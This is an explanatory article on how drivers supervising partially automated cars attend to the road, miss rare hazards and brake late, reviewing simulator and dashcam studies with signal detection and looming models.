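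Traffic and darkness only roughly predict when the driver will need to intervene. A driver who relaxes on a clear motorway at noon is usually right to expect fewer hazards, but the car may be no better at detecting a stationary object there.

Morando also found that sights, sounds and felt motion drew drivers' eyes back to the road when a conflict was developing. One such cue is the deceleration drivers feel when the car brakes automatically. If the car fails to detect an obstacle, it does not brake, and the driver loses this cue when it would be most useful.

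### Reading the traffic ahead

Other vehicles' movements can give a driver a more specific warning. A car in the next lane that is closing on a slow truck may be about to pull out, although its driver could brake instead. Researchers at the University of Toronto call such signs anticipatory cues and have studied whether drivers supervising automation use them.

*Anticipatory Driving in Automated Vehicles*, by He, DeGuzman and Donmez, tested 16 experienced and 16 novice drivers in a simulated Level 2 car. Half of each group had a secondary task, scrolling through similar phrases on a touchscreen beside the steering wheel to find a match. The researchers told them they would earn 20 Canadian cents for each right answer and lose 40 for each wrong one. Each driver completed four drives of about five minutes, and a situation like the one with the truck arose near the end of each. The automation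 could handle all of these situations, but the drivers did not know that, and it had failed once during practice.

The touchscreen made drivers take 2.7 seconds longer to look at the cues, which on average were visible for only 8 to 14 seconds before the event began. It also reduced the share of that time they spent looking at the cues by 16 percentage points.

The researchers also recorded what drivers did before the event, because a driver can look at a cue without understanding it. They counted braking early or lowering the set speed as an action. Since a driver who anticipated the event might reasonably let the car handle it, they also counted preparations, such as moving a foot to the brake pedal or hovering a finger over the button that disengages the automation. In the 128 drives, they saw 25 actions and 13 cases of preparation without action. Eight of the 13 were hand movements, seven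 of them by experienced drivers.

The odds of acting or preparing to act were 2.9 times as high for experienced drivers as for novices (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 7.3). For example, if novices did so in 20% of drives, experienced drivers would do so in about 42%. With the touchscreen, the odds were about a third of what they were without it (95% confidence interval for the ratio 0.14 to 0.86).

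These effects are less certain than those on gaze. When He and colleagues analysed actions alone, neither experience nor the touchscreen made a significant difference, so the effects depend on including the 13 preparations. They also counted a movement as anticipatory only if the driver had looked at the cues at least once. This rule excludes stray movements, but it also means that a driver who never looked away from the touchscreen could not be counted as anticipating anything.

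It is also unclear what experienced drivers did better. They looked at the cues only slightly more than novices, and the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers suggest that experienced drivers were better at interpreting what they saw. They may instead have been more ready to step in because they had less faith in automation. They scored a point lower than novices on a five-point scale of complacency about everyday automated devices such as cash machines. They were also about 17 years older on average, so age could account for some of the difference. Trust in the simulated car did not predict who would act or prepare.

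Automation seems to help people watch for cues when they have nothing else to do. In *The Effect of Driving Automation on Drivers’ Anticipatory Glances*, He, Kanaan and Donmez (2021) compared these 32 drivers with 32 others who had driven manually in the same situations. Without a touchscreen, the share of time spent looking at the cues was 10 percentage points higher among the Level 2 drivers, perhaps because they did not have to steer. This difference disappeared when drivers had a touchscreen.

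Automation also made the touchscreen more absorbing. When the touchscreen was available, the share of time drivers spent looking at the road fell by 27 percentage points in manual driving and by 46 points at Level 2. The two groups came from separate experiments, so other differences could have contributed. For instance, the experienced drivers in the Level 2 group were several years older. Still, the pattern fits SEEV, in which a driver freed from steering gives the spare attention to whatever has the highest score.

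*Understanding and Supporting Anticipatory Driving in Automated Vehicles* (He, 2020) reports a third Toronto experiment, which tested a display that showed what the automation could currently handle and told drivers when to take over. Drivers anticipated less with that display, possibly because they relied on it too much. A version that also showed the surrounding traffic seemed to support anticipation. Drivers who expect the car to tell them when to take over have less reason to work it out for themselves, which is dangerous if the car cannot always alert them.

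### Emails, billboards and missed hazards

The Toronto drivers could have missed every cue without crashing. Other experiments have looked at whether secondary tasks make supervising drivers miss hazards.

Zangi and colleagues randomly assigned 37 people to two groups in a simulator. One group drove once manually and once with Level 2 automation, in either order, without a secondary task. The other drove twice at Level 2, once with a task that required their eyes and hands. According to Connected Automated Driving's *MEDIATOR project* (2022), drivers were less aware of hazards and had a higher mental workload when they did the task. Their chance of identifying a hazard while doing the task also depended on how they divided their time between it and the road.

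The first result is good evidence that the task itself caused the problem, because the researchers compared the same people with and without it. The result on how drivers divided their time is weaker evidence of cause, because the drivers chose how to divide it. Those who checked the road in a more useful pattern may also have been better at spotting hazards for other reasons.

In an experiment in a motion-based simulator at the University of Iowa, 24 drivers sorted emails on a phone while a Level 2 car drove them through traffic jams and congested motorways. They were told to keep monitoring the road, but their pay depended on how many emails they handled correctly. At the end, the vehicle ahead swerved, revealing a dead deer in the lane a little under five seconds away. The car did not detect the deer, and the three drivers who were slowest to look up hit it before they could take control.

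The researchers sorted 30-second stretches of gaze into four patterns, from "disengaged" to "engaged" with the road. Just before the deer appeared, no driver was in the engaged pattern. A model based only on each driver's recent glances predicted a range of times when that driver would next look up, and the actual times fell within those ranges. This suggests that drivers looked up out of habit rather than because they sensed danger. The ranges were wide, though, so this is a lenient test.

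The experiment probably exaggerates how much drivers would neglect the road in their own cars. Participants earned money for emails, and the simulated car had no system to check whether they were watching the road. The experiment also had no group without a phone, so it cannot show how many people would have hit the deer anyway.

People can become distracted without a phone. Jalal Eddine and colleagues had 27 volunteers drive on a simulated motorway for ten minutes manually and ten minutes with Level 2 automation, in varying order. Each drive passed ten billboards. The volunteers learned about the memory test only afterwards.

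| Measure | Manual | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Times drivers fixed their eyes on a billboard | 12.3 | 22.6 |
| Billboards recognised afterwards, out of ten | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Share recognised of those looked at | 51% | about 70% |
| Time looking at the road and mirrors | 65% | 42% |

The drivers remembered more of what they had looked at, so they were not just gazing around while thinking about something else. They also rated the automated drive as far less mentally demanding than the manual drive, at 10 compared with 19 on a scale that goes up to 21. In both conditions, they recognised slightly more billboards than the eye tracker recorded them looking at. Guessing may explain a little of this, and the tracker probably missed some brief looks.

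The road was straight, no vehicle was in front and nothing went wrong, so the drivers who read billboards may have judged correctly that they had attention to spare. Reading a billboard also keeps the eyes closer to the road than looking at a phone in the lap. The researchers worry that reading billboards would slow a driver's return to the road in an emergency, but they did not test this by staging an emergency.

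The car's own screens can also draw drivers' attention. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, 34 people with no secondary task looked longer at a tablet showing the car's status when the automation was on. The car was Level 3 and issued takeover requests, so its drivers had more reason to look at the display than Level 2 drivers would.

### Does anticipating hazards reduce distraction?

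Drivers who anticipate hazards seem to divert less attention from the road. In the Toronto Level 2 experiment, in drives where drivers with the touchscreen acted or prepared before the event, the share of time they spent looking at the screen fell by 27 percentage points once the cues appeared. It did not change significantly in the other drives. The rate of long glances at the screen fell by 60% in the drives where drivers acted or prepared early and by 26% in the others.

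This has at least three possible explanations. Anticipating trouble may lead people to put a task aside, a task may keep them from noticing trouble, or experienced drivers may be better at both noticing trouble and putting tasks aside. The same explanations could apply to the low attention of drivers who later crashed on a test track.

The evidence is strongest that secondary tasks reduce anticipation, because researchers can decide who gets a task. He and colleagues assigned the touchscreen task at random, and Zangi and colleagues compared the same drivers with and without a task, so neither result could arise just because careful drivers avoid secondary tasks.

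To test whether anticipating a hazard also reduces attention to a secondary task, researchers have to change what drivers anticipate. The Toronto experiment did this in a limited way, since the researchers chose when the cues would appear. Across all drivers with a touchscreen, time spent looking at it fell by 12 percentage points after the cues became visible, and the rate of long glances fell by 35%. People therefore put a task aside when they see trouble developing. The two effects probably reinforce each other, because a driver who looks up may see the cue and keep watching, while one who is absorbed in the task misses it.

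But a driver's response to visible trouble is different from what the driver expects on an empty road. Every driver in the experiment had met the same failure during practice, so the experiment could not show what effect a different expectation would have had. A better design would randomly assign drivers to different failure rates over several drives, then record their glances on a stretch where nothing happens. Some evidence of this kind comes from a 2020 experiment, cited by He and colleagues, in which drivers looked at the road more where gaps in the lane markings made the steering assistance fail. A fall in video watching after a surprise event also fits the idea that expecting to act reduces distraction.

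Experience is the hardest explanation to test because researchers cannot randomly assign people ten years of driving. Comparing drivers with themselves removes stable differences between people. Researchers could also train a random half of a group of novices to read traffic, then test whether that half uses their phones less than the other half. Naturalistic recordings can show whether a driver looked at a phone before or after a cue appeared, but they cannot separate the explanations by themselves.

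Some evidence also suggests that good anticipation can go with more distraction. In another Toronto experiment, which He and colleagues describe, a display in the car showed the surrounding traffic. Experienced drivers with this display took more long glances at a secondary task than novices did, but kept safer gaps to other vehicles. They may have looked away more because they could better judge when it was safe.

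Measuring only eyes-off-road time would make those drivers look more dangerous. To find out whether they were, researchers would have to record what was happening on the road during each glance away and how often the car needed help at that moment. Timing glances well also protects a driver only from hazards that give some warning.

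## Why rare hazards are missed by drivers who are looking

Drivers can miss a hazard while looking straight at the road. The SEEV model roughly predicts where they look, but they still have to interpret what they see, such as a car edging forward at a junction or a dark shape in the lane. The rarer drivers think hazards are, the more evidence they tend to need before they treat something as a hazard. People therefore miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

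### Sensitivity, criterion and the ideal observer

In signal detection theory, how well people can tell hazardous scenes from harmless ones is separate from how readily they report a hazard. The theory assumes that each look at the road gives the observer some amount of evidence for a hazard. Hazardous scenes give more evidence on average than harmless ones, but the amounts overlap. Any threshold for reporting a hazard will therefore produce some misses, where the observer fails to report a hazard, and some false alarms, where the observer reports one that isn't there.

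Two numbers describe the observer, both in standard deviations of the evidence:

- Sensitivity (*d′*) is the gap between the average evidence from hazardous scenes and the average from harmless ones. Fog reduces it.
- The criterion (*c*) is the observer's threshold, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. Raising it produces more misses and fewer false alarms.

If the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both kinds of scene, the error rates are

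miss rate = Φ(*c* − *d′*/2)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−*c* − *d′*/2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*.

Suppose that a share *p* of looks contain a hazard and that both errors cost the same. The observer then does best by reporting a hazard whenever one is more likely than not. Evidence at a distance *x* above the midpoint is e^(*d′x*) times as likely to come from a hazardous scene as from a harmless one, so the odds of a hazard are e^(*d′x*) × *p*/(1 − *p*). Setting these odds to 1 and solving for *x* gives the best criterion:

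*c* = ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*]/*d′*

If *d′* is 2 and half of all looks contain a hazard, the logarithm is zero, so *c* is zero and the ideal observer misses Φ(−1), or 16%, of hazards. If only 4% of looks contain a hazard, *c* is ln(24)/2, or 1.59, and the ideal observer misses Φ(0.59), or 72%, of hazards.

| Share of looks with a hazard | Best criterion (*d′* = 2) | Hazards missed | False alarms in harmless scenes |
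|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 4% | 1.59 | 72% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 2.30 | 90% | 0.05% |

The observer sees equally well in every row, but misses most rare hazards because avoiding many false alarms requires a stricter criterion. In 1,000 looks with hazards in 4%, an observer who kept *c* at zero would miss about 6 of the 40 hazards and raise 152 false alarms. With the best criterion, the observer would miss 29 hazards and raise 5 false alarms.

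For a driver, of course, missing a hazard is usually much worse than braking for nothing. If a miss costs *k* times as much as a false alarm, the best criterion becomes

*c* = ln[(1 − *p*)/(*kp*)]/*d′*

When hazards appear in 4% of looks, a *k* of 24 returns the criterion to zero and the miss rate to 16%. A higher *k* would push the criterion below zero.

Confidence in a Level 2 car can undo this correction. A missed hazard does harm only if the car also fails to deal with it, so a driver who thinks the car handles a share *r* of hazards should multiply *k* by 1 − *r*. If *r* is 99%, *k* falls from 24 to 0.24, the best criterion rises to 2.3 and the miss rate goes from 16% to 90%, even though the road and the driver's eyesight are unchanged. This assumes that responding to a hazard the car would have handled carries no penalty. Drivers have to estimate *p* and *r*, so one who overestimates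 *r* will set the criterion too high.

### Rare hazards in dashcam clips

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, tested how people respond to rare hazards in real road scenes. Drivers aged 20 to 35 watched dashcam clips lasting 333 milliseconds. Each hazardous clip ended just before the driver who filmed it visibly responded, so braking or swerving would not give the hazard away. After every clip, participants pressed one key if they saw something that would need a response on the road and another if they did not. They then saw on the screen whether they were right.

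In the first experiment, 16 people completed two sessions on different days. Hazards appeared in 220 of 440 clips (50%) in one session and in 20 of 500 (4%) in the other. Participants missed 18.2% of hazards when they were common and 39.7% when they were rare, while false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. Sensitivity did not change significantly (2.31 when hazards were common and 2.53 when they were rare), but the criterion rose from 0.24 to 0.99.

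Participants shifted their criterion less than an ideal observer would. With a *d′* of 2.53 and hazards in 4% of clips, an ideal observer would use a criterion of 1.26 and miss about half of the hazards. Participants might have made a smaller shift because they thought a miss was worse than a false alarm, but that should also have made them readier to report hazards in the 50% session, where they were slightly reluctant to report them.

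Even this partial shift toward reporting fewer hazards saved participants many mistakes. They made about 8 misses and 7 false alarms in the 500 clips of the 4% session. At the error rates of the 50% session, they would have made about 4 misses and 41 false alarms. The shift improves results in a test that counts every error equally, but it is dangerous on the road, where a missed hazard can do far more harm than a false alarm.

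Later experiments, each with new participants, varied the procedure.

| Procedure | Hazards missed when common | Hazards missed when rare |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after every clip (50% and 4%) | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| No feedback on individual clips (50% and 4%) | 23.6% | 26.6% |
| Feedback only after a missed hazard (50% and 4%) | 16.1% | 25.6% |
| Chance to correct each answer (50% and 4%) | 18.0% | 34.1% |
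| Lower rates (10% and 1%) | 36.6% | 56.9% |

Letting people correct their answers tested whether they were just pressing "no hazard" out of habit. Habit seems to explain only a small part of the effect, because the miss rate still nearly doubled even with corrections allowed.

In the experiment with the lowest hazard rates, half of the 32 participants read a warning that people often miss rare events and should look out for them, with the reminder that "if you don't find it often, you often don't find it". The warning made no significant difference. Each participant saw only five hazards in the 1% session, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but the warning clearly did not solve the problem. According to *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, expectations about target frequency affect a search differently depending on whether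 they come from experience or instructions.

### Feedback and wandering minds

Without feedback, the difference between 26.6% and 23.6% could have been due to chance. Participants had still been told that hazards would be rare, so telling them seems to have had little effect until feedback confirmed it.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, which included searches for letters, weapons in luggage and abnormalities in medical images. Rarity raised the criterion, the amount of evidence people needed before reporting a target, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. It had no reliable effect on sensitivity, their ability to tell targets from non-targets. The criterion shift was about one standard deviation larger in experiments that gave feedback after every trial.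 Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average is probably too high.

Drivers can judge for themselves whether they responded correctly, even without feedback on a screen. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that thoughts such as "I did not need to brake" may make drivers less likely to respond to real hazards. Drivers supervising a partially automated car may have such thoughts especially often, because each time the car handles a hazard, doing nothing seems to have been fine.

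People may also miss rare targets because they are thinking about something else. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. Participants whose minds had wandered were more likely to miss the target, especially when targets were rare. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, target frequency added little to predictions of misses in most of the analyses.

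Dewis and colleagues conclude that mind wandering explains much of the low-prevalence effect but probably not all of it. Their participants got no feedback, and the criterion shifts least without feedback, so mind wandering may explain less of the effect in the dashcam experiments. The researchers also did not control when participants' minds wandered, so something else, such as tiredness, could have caused both the wandering and the misses. If they are right, though, a driver can miss a rare hazard without having weighed the evidence.

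### Dangerous hazards and unfamiliar vehicles

In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, Song and Wolfe (2024) tested whether people missed only minor hazards. They combined the dashcam results with danger ratings from 48 other drivers and sorted the hazards into four equal groups by danger. In the experiment with feedback after every clip, rarity raised the miss rate by 32 percentage points for the least dangerous group and 12 points for the most dangerous. People missed fewer of the most dangerous hazards overall, but they still missed them at least twice as often when hazards were rare as when they were common.

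The other four experiments provide weaker evidence for the most dangerous group of hazards. Rarity raised the miss rate in all four, by 4 to 12 percentage points, but no increase was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The increase was only 6 points when participants could correct their answers, which suggests that some misses of obvious hazards were accidental responses. Severe danger seems to reduce the low-prevalence effect substantially, but these experiments cannot show whether it ever eliminates the effect.

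Clips lasting a third of a second are also very different from continuous driving. Beanland, Lenné and Underwood (2014), in *Safety in numbers*, used a driving simulator instead. HealthDay's *Drivers often unaware of motorcycles raising crash risk* (2014) reports that half of the 40 drivers encountered many motorcycles and few buses, and the other half the reverse. The researchers told everyone to watch for both. Drivers detected a vehicle type sooner when it was common. At 60 km/h, this gave them an extra 3 seconds to respond to motorcycles and 4.4 seconds to respond to buses, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Would Motorcyclists Be Safer If There Were More of Them?* (2014). A car travels 50 metres in 3 seconds at that speed.

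The drivers were looking for particular vehicles, most of which posed no danger, so the gains might be smaller for real hazards. But the experiment shows that expectations can be specific, so a driver who expects slowing vehicles may still be slow to recognise a stationary object.

Expecting a hazard also seems to speed up responses to hazards in general. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people who heard a warning as a hazard appeared took 0.28 seconds to respond when every clip contained a hazard and 1.67 seconds when half did. These figures come from separate experiments, so other differences may have contributed.

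### How detection declines during a drive

People get worse at detecting rare, unpredictable events the longer they watch for them, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Underload on the Road* notes that most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off.

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton looked for this decline in a simulated automated car. Participants spent 40 minutes monitoring the road for hazards. They detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly as the drive went on, and they found the task demanding and stressful.

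Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a follow-up with 60 drivers that tested whether they detect hazards less well when monitoring is harder. The car drove itself along a foggy rural road at 60 mph, passing other cars that had stopped at junctions. About 5% of these stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane, and drivers had to press a button on the steering wheel when they saw one that did. Each stopped car was visible for about a third of a second. Some drivers passed one every two seconds, and others every four. The stopped cars either alternated between the left and right sides of the road or appeared on a random side.

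Drivers detected fewer hazards when the cars came faster or from unpredictable sides. Detection also fell over time in all four versions, mostly between the first and second ten minutes. It fell by 20% in the hardest version and 6% in the easiest, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Drivers became less sensitive to hazards and more reluctant to press the button. Some of the reluctance may have been a low-prevalence effect. In the practice drive, 10% of the stopped cars were hazards, compared with about half that share in the main drive, so drivers may have started out expecting too many hazards and then adjusted. This adjustment would not explain the loss of sensitivity, which the researchers attribute to overload, where constant monitoring uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them.

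The opposing view is that drivers are underloaded, so they get bored and their minds drift. *Underload on the Road* notes that undemanding tasks are more likely to produce a decline. The follow-up is good evidence that its task overloaded people, since they had to judge 15 or 30 briefly visible cars a minute. Underload seems more plausible for a driver on an empty motorway, who has almost nothing to judge.

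Automation appears to make the decline worse. In *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*, Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) used a similar task to compare manual and partially automated driving. Performance held steady over time in manual driving, but with partial automation, drivers became worse at telling hazardous cars from harmless ones and raised more false alarms. Growing reluctance to respond would have reduced false alarms, so it cannot explain this result.

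In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues tested drivers on real roads in four cars, including a Tesla Model 3. Performance on a detection task declined more steeply with Level 2 automation than in manual driving. In such tasks, people usually press a button when they notice a simple signal, such as a light or a vibration. These tasks measure general alertness, but an alert driver may still misjudge a hazard.

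### Questions, probes and practice as remedies

A second task might help underloaded drivers notice hazards, but it should make overloaded drivers worse at noticing them. Mishler and Chen tested this in *Boring but Demanding* with 117 people who watched a 45-minute video of a simulated Level 2 drive. An oncoming vehicle passed every two seconds, and participants pressed the space bar when one crossed the centre line, as 68 of the 1,350 vehicles did. One group only watched for these vehicles. Another also answered eight spoken yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, such as whether January is the first month of the year. A third answered eight questions about the drive, such as whether the speed limit was 55 mph.

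| Group | Hazards detected | Hazards missed out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 94.5% | 3.7 |
| General knowledge | 98.0% | 1.4 |
| Questions about the drive | 94.5% | 3.7 |

The general-knowledge questions cut misses by more than half, although responses slowed over time in all three groups. Mishler and Chen suggest that any question can re-engage a bored driver, but that questions about the drive also made people search the scene, which competed with looking for hazards. They conclude that both underload and overload contribute to the decline. This explanation fits the results, but they arrived at it afterwards, and neither theory had predicted that only one kind of question would help.

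The result is compatible with the evidence that phones and touchscreens make drivers miss hazards. The questions came less than once every five minutes on average, took a few seconds and let drivers keep their eyes on the road. The researchers never asked one while a hazard was present, so the experiment measured the benefit of interruptions but not the harm they could do during a hazard.

Another idea is to give people extra targets to find. Paavola and Moore (2025), in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, asked people to watch pulsing grey disks and spot any that stayed faint too long. People missed a larger share of these targets when the targets were rare. Half of the participants also had to respond to occasional red flashes. This narrowed the gap between rare and common targets, but only because those participants missed more of the common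 ones.

Short bursts of practice look more promising. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people searching for rare targets occasionally did a brief block with many targets and immediate feedback. They became readier to report targets, and remained so in the next block, when targets were rare again. Level 2 drivers could do similar practice in a simulator, but the effect would need to last through months of uneventful driving, and experiments that last a few hours cannot show whether it would.

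### Do imminent hazards capture attention anyway?

Expecting few hazards might not matter much if a hazard grabs the driver's attention once it is close. Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016) found some support for this in *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance*. Participants sat in a stationary car and did visual tasks of various lengths. They then saw a projected road scene and pressed a hand-held button if they saw a hazard. The time they had spent looking away did not affect how often or how fast they detected imminent hazards. Glaser and colleagues conclude that such hazards capture attention automatically, without the driver needing to understand the wider situation.

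This result suggests that a driver can recognise a hazard quickly even after a long distraction, which is encouraging for systems that direct a driver's eyes to one. But the experiment varied how long people looked away, while the low-prevalence effect depends on how often they expect a hazard. The participants knew that each new scene might contain a hazard and that they had to report it, a prompt that a driver looking up from a phone after months of uneventful driving doesn't have.

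Looming may also capture the driver's attention too late, because it is weak until an object is close. For an object of width *w* that is *T* seconds away at a closing speed *v*, the image grows by roughly *w*/(*vT*²) radians per second. At 70 km/h, the image of a stationary car 1.8 metres wide grows by about 0.05 degrees per second when the car is ten seconds away, 0.6 at three seconds and 5 at one second. The cue is therefore about a hundred times weaker at ten seconds, when the driver could still stop comfortably, than at one second. Even noticing the object in time is not always enough, since some drivers on test tracks saw the obstacle and still hit it.

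### From pressing a button to driving

Button-press tasks show that rarity can change how people judge a scene, but researchers cannot use them to estimate how often drivers miss hazards. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between the often-cited classic vigilance tasks and the tasks used in driving studies. Hazards are also far too common in most experiments. As Song and Wolfe point out, even the 1% session showed people about ten hazards an hour, and the follow-up by Greenlee and colleagues had 48 or 96 an hour. The low-prevalence effect could be stronger on the road, where a driver may go months without a hazard.

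Expertise and serious consequences do not remove the low-prevalence effect, although the higher stakes of driving should make drivers readier to respond. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss rare targets.

The largest difference is that a driver gets more than one look. If hazards appeared in one look in 10,000, an ideal observer with a *d′* of 2 who weighted misses and false alarms equally would miss nearly all of them. Real drivers clearly do better, partly because the evidence improves as the car gets closer. At the same rarity, the ideal observer would miss about 25% of hazards at a *d′* of 5 and only 0.2% at a *d′* of 8. On the road, a high criterion would therefore often delay a response instead of preventing it. The drivers Beanland and colleagues tested similarly noticed the rarer vehicles later.

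## Why drivers intervene late or not at all

A driver who has noticed a hazard still has to decide whether it needs a response and, in a partially automated car, whether the car will respond. At 70 km/h, the car travels 19 metres for every second the driver waits to find out. Researchers have tried to explain how long drivers wait by what the drivers see as the gap closes and what they expected to see.

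### Looming and the last chance to brake

Looming is weak until an object is close. For an object of width *W*, approached at speed *v* from distance *d*, the formula is

looming ≈ *W* × *v*/*d*²

The table applies this to a stationary car 1.8 metres wide, approached at 70 km/h.

| Distance | Time to collision | Looming (radians per second) | Inverse time to collision (per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
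| 60 m | 3.1 s | 0.010 | 0.32 |
| 30 m | 1.5 s | 0.039 | 0.65 |
| 20 m | 1.0 s | 0.087 | 0.97 |

Looming quadruples when the distance halves, and at 20 metres it is nine times as strong as it was at 60. But a car braking hard, at 8 m/s², needs about 24 metres to stop from this speed, so at 20 metres the driver can no longer stop in time.

Drivers could judge the quantity in the last column without knowing the object's width or distance. Looming divided by the angle the object fills, about *W*/*d* radians, equals *v*/*d*, or 1 divided by the time to collision. Both looming and the angle are visible in the image, and D. N. Lee proposed in 1976 that drivers use their ratio to control braking.

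To stop before a stationary obstacle, a driver has to start braking at least *v*/(2*a*) seconds before impact, where *v* is the speed and *a* is the deceleration. At 8 m/s², that is 1.2 seconds at 70 km/h and 2.3 seconds at 130 km/h. A driver who always starts braking 3.3 seconds from a collision therefore has 2.1 seconds to spare at 70 km/h but only 1.0 at 130 km/h.

### Evidence that builds up to a threshold

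Reaction time depends heavily on the situation, though traffic researchers have often treated it as a property of the driver. In *How do drivers respond to silent automation failures?*, Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues pooled five simulator experiments on manual driving in which a vehicle ahead braked unexpectedly. Drivers took an average of 1.0 seconds to brake when a much slower vehicle was 1.3 seconds ahead, and 3.3 seconds when the vehicle ahead had a five-second lead.

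They explain this with a model in which evidence for braking builds up over time:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *ε* − *m* + noise

The driver brakes when the accumulated evidence, *A*, reaches 1. The looming prediction error, *ε*, is the inverse time to collision that the driver sees minus the one the driver expected. The gain, *k*, sets how quickly this error turns into evidence. The term *m* covers all other evidence for or against braking, and the noise makes responses vary from one occasion to the next.

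A driver following another vehicle at a steady distance expects no looming, so any looming counts as a prediction error. Strong looming reaches the threshold sooner than weak looming, so the model produces faster reactions in urgent situations without assuming that some drivers are faster than others. With *k* at 2.7 and *m* at zero, it accounted for 77% of the variance in the five averages. However, five averages are a weak test, and the experiments used different vehicles and simulators.

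### When the driver expects the car to brake

A driver supervising automation expects some looming. When a vehicle ahead slows down, its image should grow briefly and then stop growing as the driver's own car brakes. While the view matches this expectation, *ε* stays close to zero and little evidence builds up, even if the driver is watching closely.

Suppose a stationary car comes into view three seconds ahead at 70 km/h, and the automation doesn't brake. After *t* seconds, the inverse time to collision is 1/(3 − *t*) per second. A driver who expects the automation to brake evenly and stop just short of the obstacle would predict 2/(6 − *t*). Both values start at 1/3, so the driver sees nothing wrong at first.

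The table shows when drivers with different expectations would start braking. The calculations omit *m* and the noise. The second driver expects no help from the car but is less alert, so evidence builds up more slowly. The impact speeds assume that the car decelerates at 8 m/s² as soon as the driver brakes.

| Driver | *k* | Time left when braking starts | Distance left | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
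| Expects no help from the car | 2.7 | 2.1 s | 40 m | Stops in time |
| Expects no help, less alert | 1.1 | 1.2 s | 23.5 m | 5 km/h |
| Expects the car to brake evenly | 2.7 | 0.9 s | 17 m | 38 km/h |
| Expects the car to brake hard at the last moment | 2.7 | 0.3 s | 7 m | 59 km/h |

The last driver sees nothing unexpected until 1.2 seconds before impact, the latest moment at which braking could prevent the crash. Better eyesight or more attention would not help. Because moving a foot to the pedal also takes time, this driver might hit the obstacle without visibly responding.

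The example applies a model of braking vehicles to a stationary vehicle, so the exact figures mean little. But it shows how confidence in the car's abilities could delay a driver's intervention. The harder a driver thinks the car can brake, the longer they can believe it is about to brake when it has failed to detect an obstacle. A display of the car's planned actions might show the driver sooner whether it is going to brake.

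### Predictive processing

The idea that drivers respond to unexpected looming comes from predictive processing, a broader theory of the brain that Engström, Bärgman and colleagues (2017) applied to driving in *Great expectations*. According to the theory, the brain constantly predicts sensory input and works to reduce its prediction errors, either by changing the prediction or by acting to make it come true. A driver who sees the vehicle ahead unexpectedly getting larger can accept that the gap is closing or brake to stop it closing.

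In one near-crash in manual driving, a driver approached a truck that was about to leave the road and did not slow down, presumably because the truck would be gone in time. Another vehicle then blocked the truck's exit. The driver's response was very late if measured from when the truck began to loom, but it may have been quick if measured from when it became clear that the truck was not leaving. Three of 30 heavy-vehicle crashes in an earlier analysis followed a similar pattern. The drivers kept up their speed on a motorway on-ramp with a stopped vehicle ahead, apparently because they expected to merge.

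According to the theory, the brain also gives more weight to errors in predictions it makes with confidence, and looks for more information when it is unsure. Engström and colleagues suggest treating trust in automation as confidence in predictions about what the car will do. A driver who is certain that the car will cope expects to learn nothing from checking, and so stops checking. The same expectation can therefore make drivers watch the road less and respond later to what they do see.

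Drivers' confident predictions fail for different reasons. Some drivers misjudge the car, for instance because they have used its steering assistance only on clear roads and assume it works as well in snow. Others judge its reliability correctly but still meet one of the rare hazards it cannot handle. Teaching drivers the true odds would help the first group but not the second.

Making drivers less certain might help, at least for a while. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, crashes fell significantly, although many people had expected them to rise. Crashes took two years to return to their earlier level. Engström and colleagues suggest that drivers were careful because they did not trust their own predictions and relaxed as they got used to the new side.

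*Great expectations* is theoretical and reports no new experiment. Its main weakness is that its explanation of late responses can become circular. In the truck example, the only evidence that the driver expected the truck to leave is that the driver did not brake, which is also what the expectation is supposed to explain. A driver who was daydreaming or had misjudged the distance might also have failed to brake. To test the theory, researchers need evidence of drivers' expectations that is independent of the late response.

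### Expectation or low alertness?

The main rival explanation is that supervising a car is dull, so drivers become less alert. The same looming then produces evidence more slowly, which the model represents as a lower *k*. The two explanations make slightly different predictions. If *k* is lower, automation should delay drivers much more in gentle situations than in urgent ones. If drivers are waiting for the car to brake, the delay should depend less on urgency.

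Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues tested this with 49 drivers in a moving simulator in Gothenburg. Each followed a van at 100 km/h for about 25 minutes with ordinary cruise control, which only holds a speed, and then for another 25 minutes with adaptive cruise control. The van braked six times in each drive. In the second drive, the adaptive system failed without warning when the van braked for the third and sixth times.

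Drivers took longer to brake when the adaptive system failed than when they had ordinary cruise control and knew they had to brake themselves. The effect was large and consistent. With either system, drivers braked sooner when the van ahead slowed more sharply. The extra delay with the adaptive system did not depend significantly on how sharply the van braked. This slightly favours the expectation account, although the trend was in the direction expected if low alertness were the cause.

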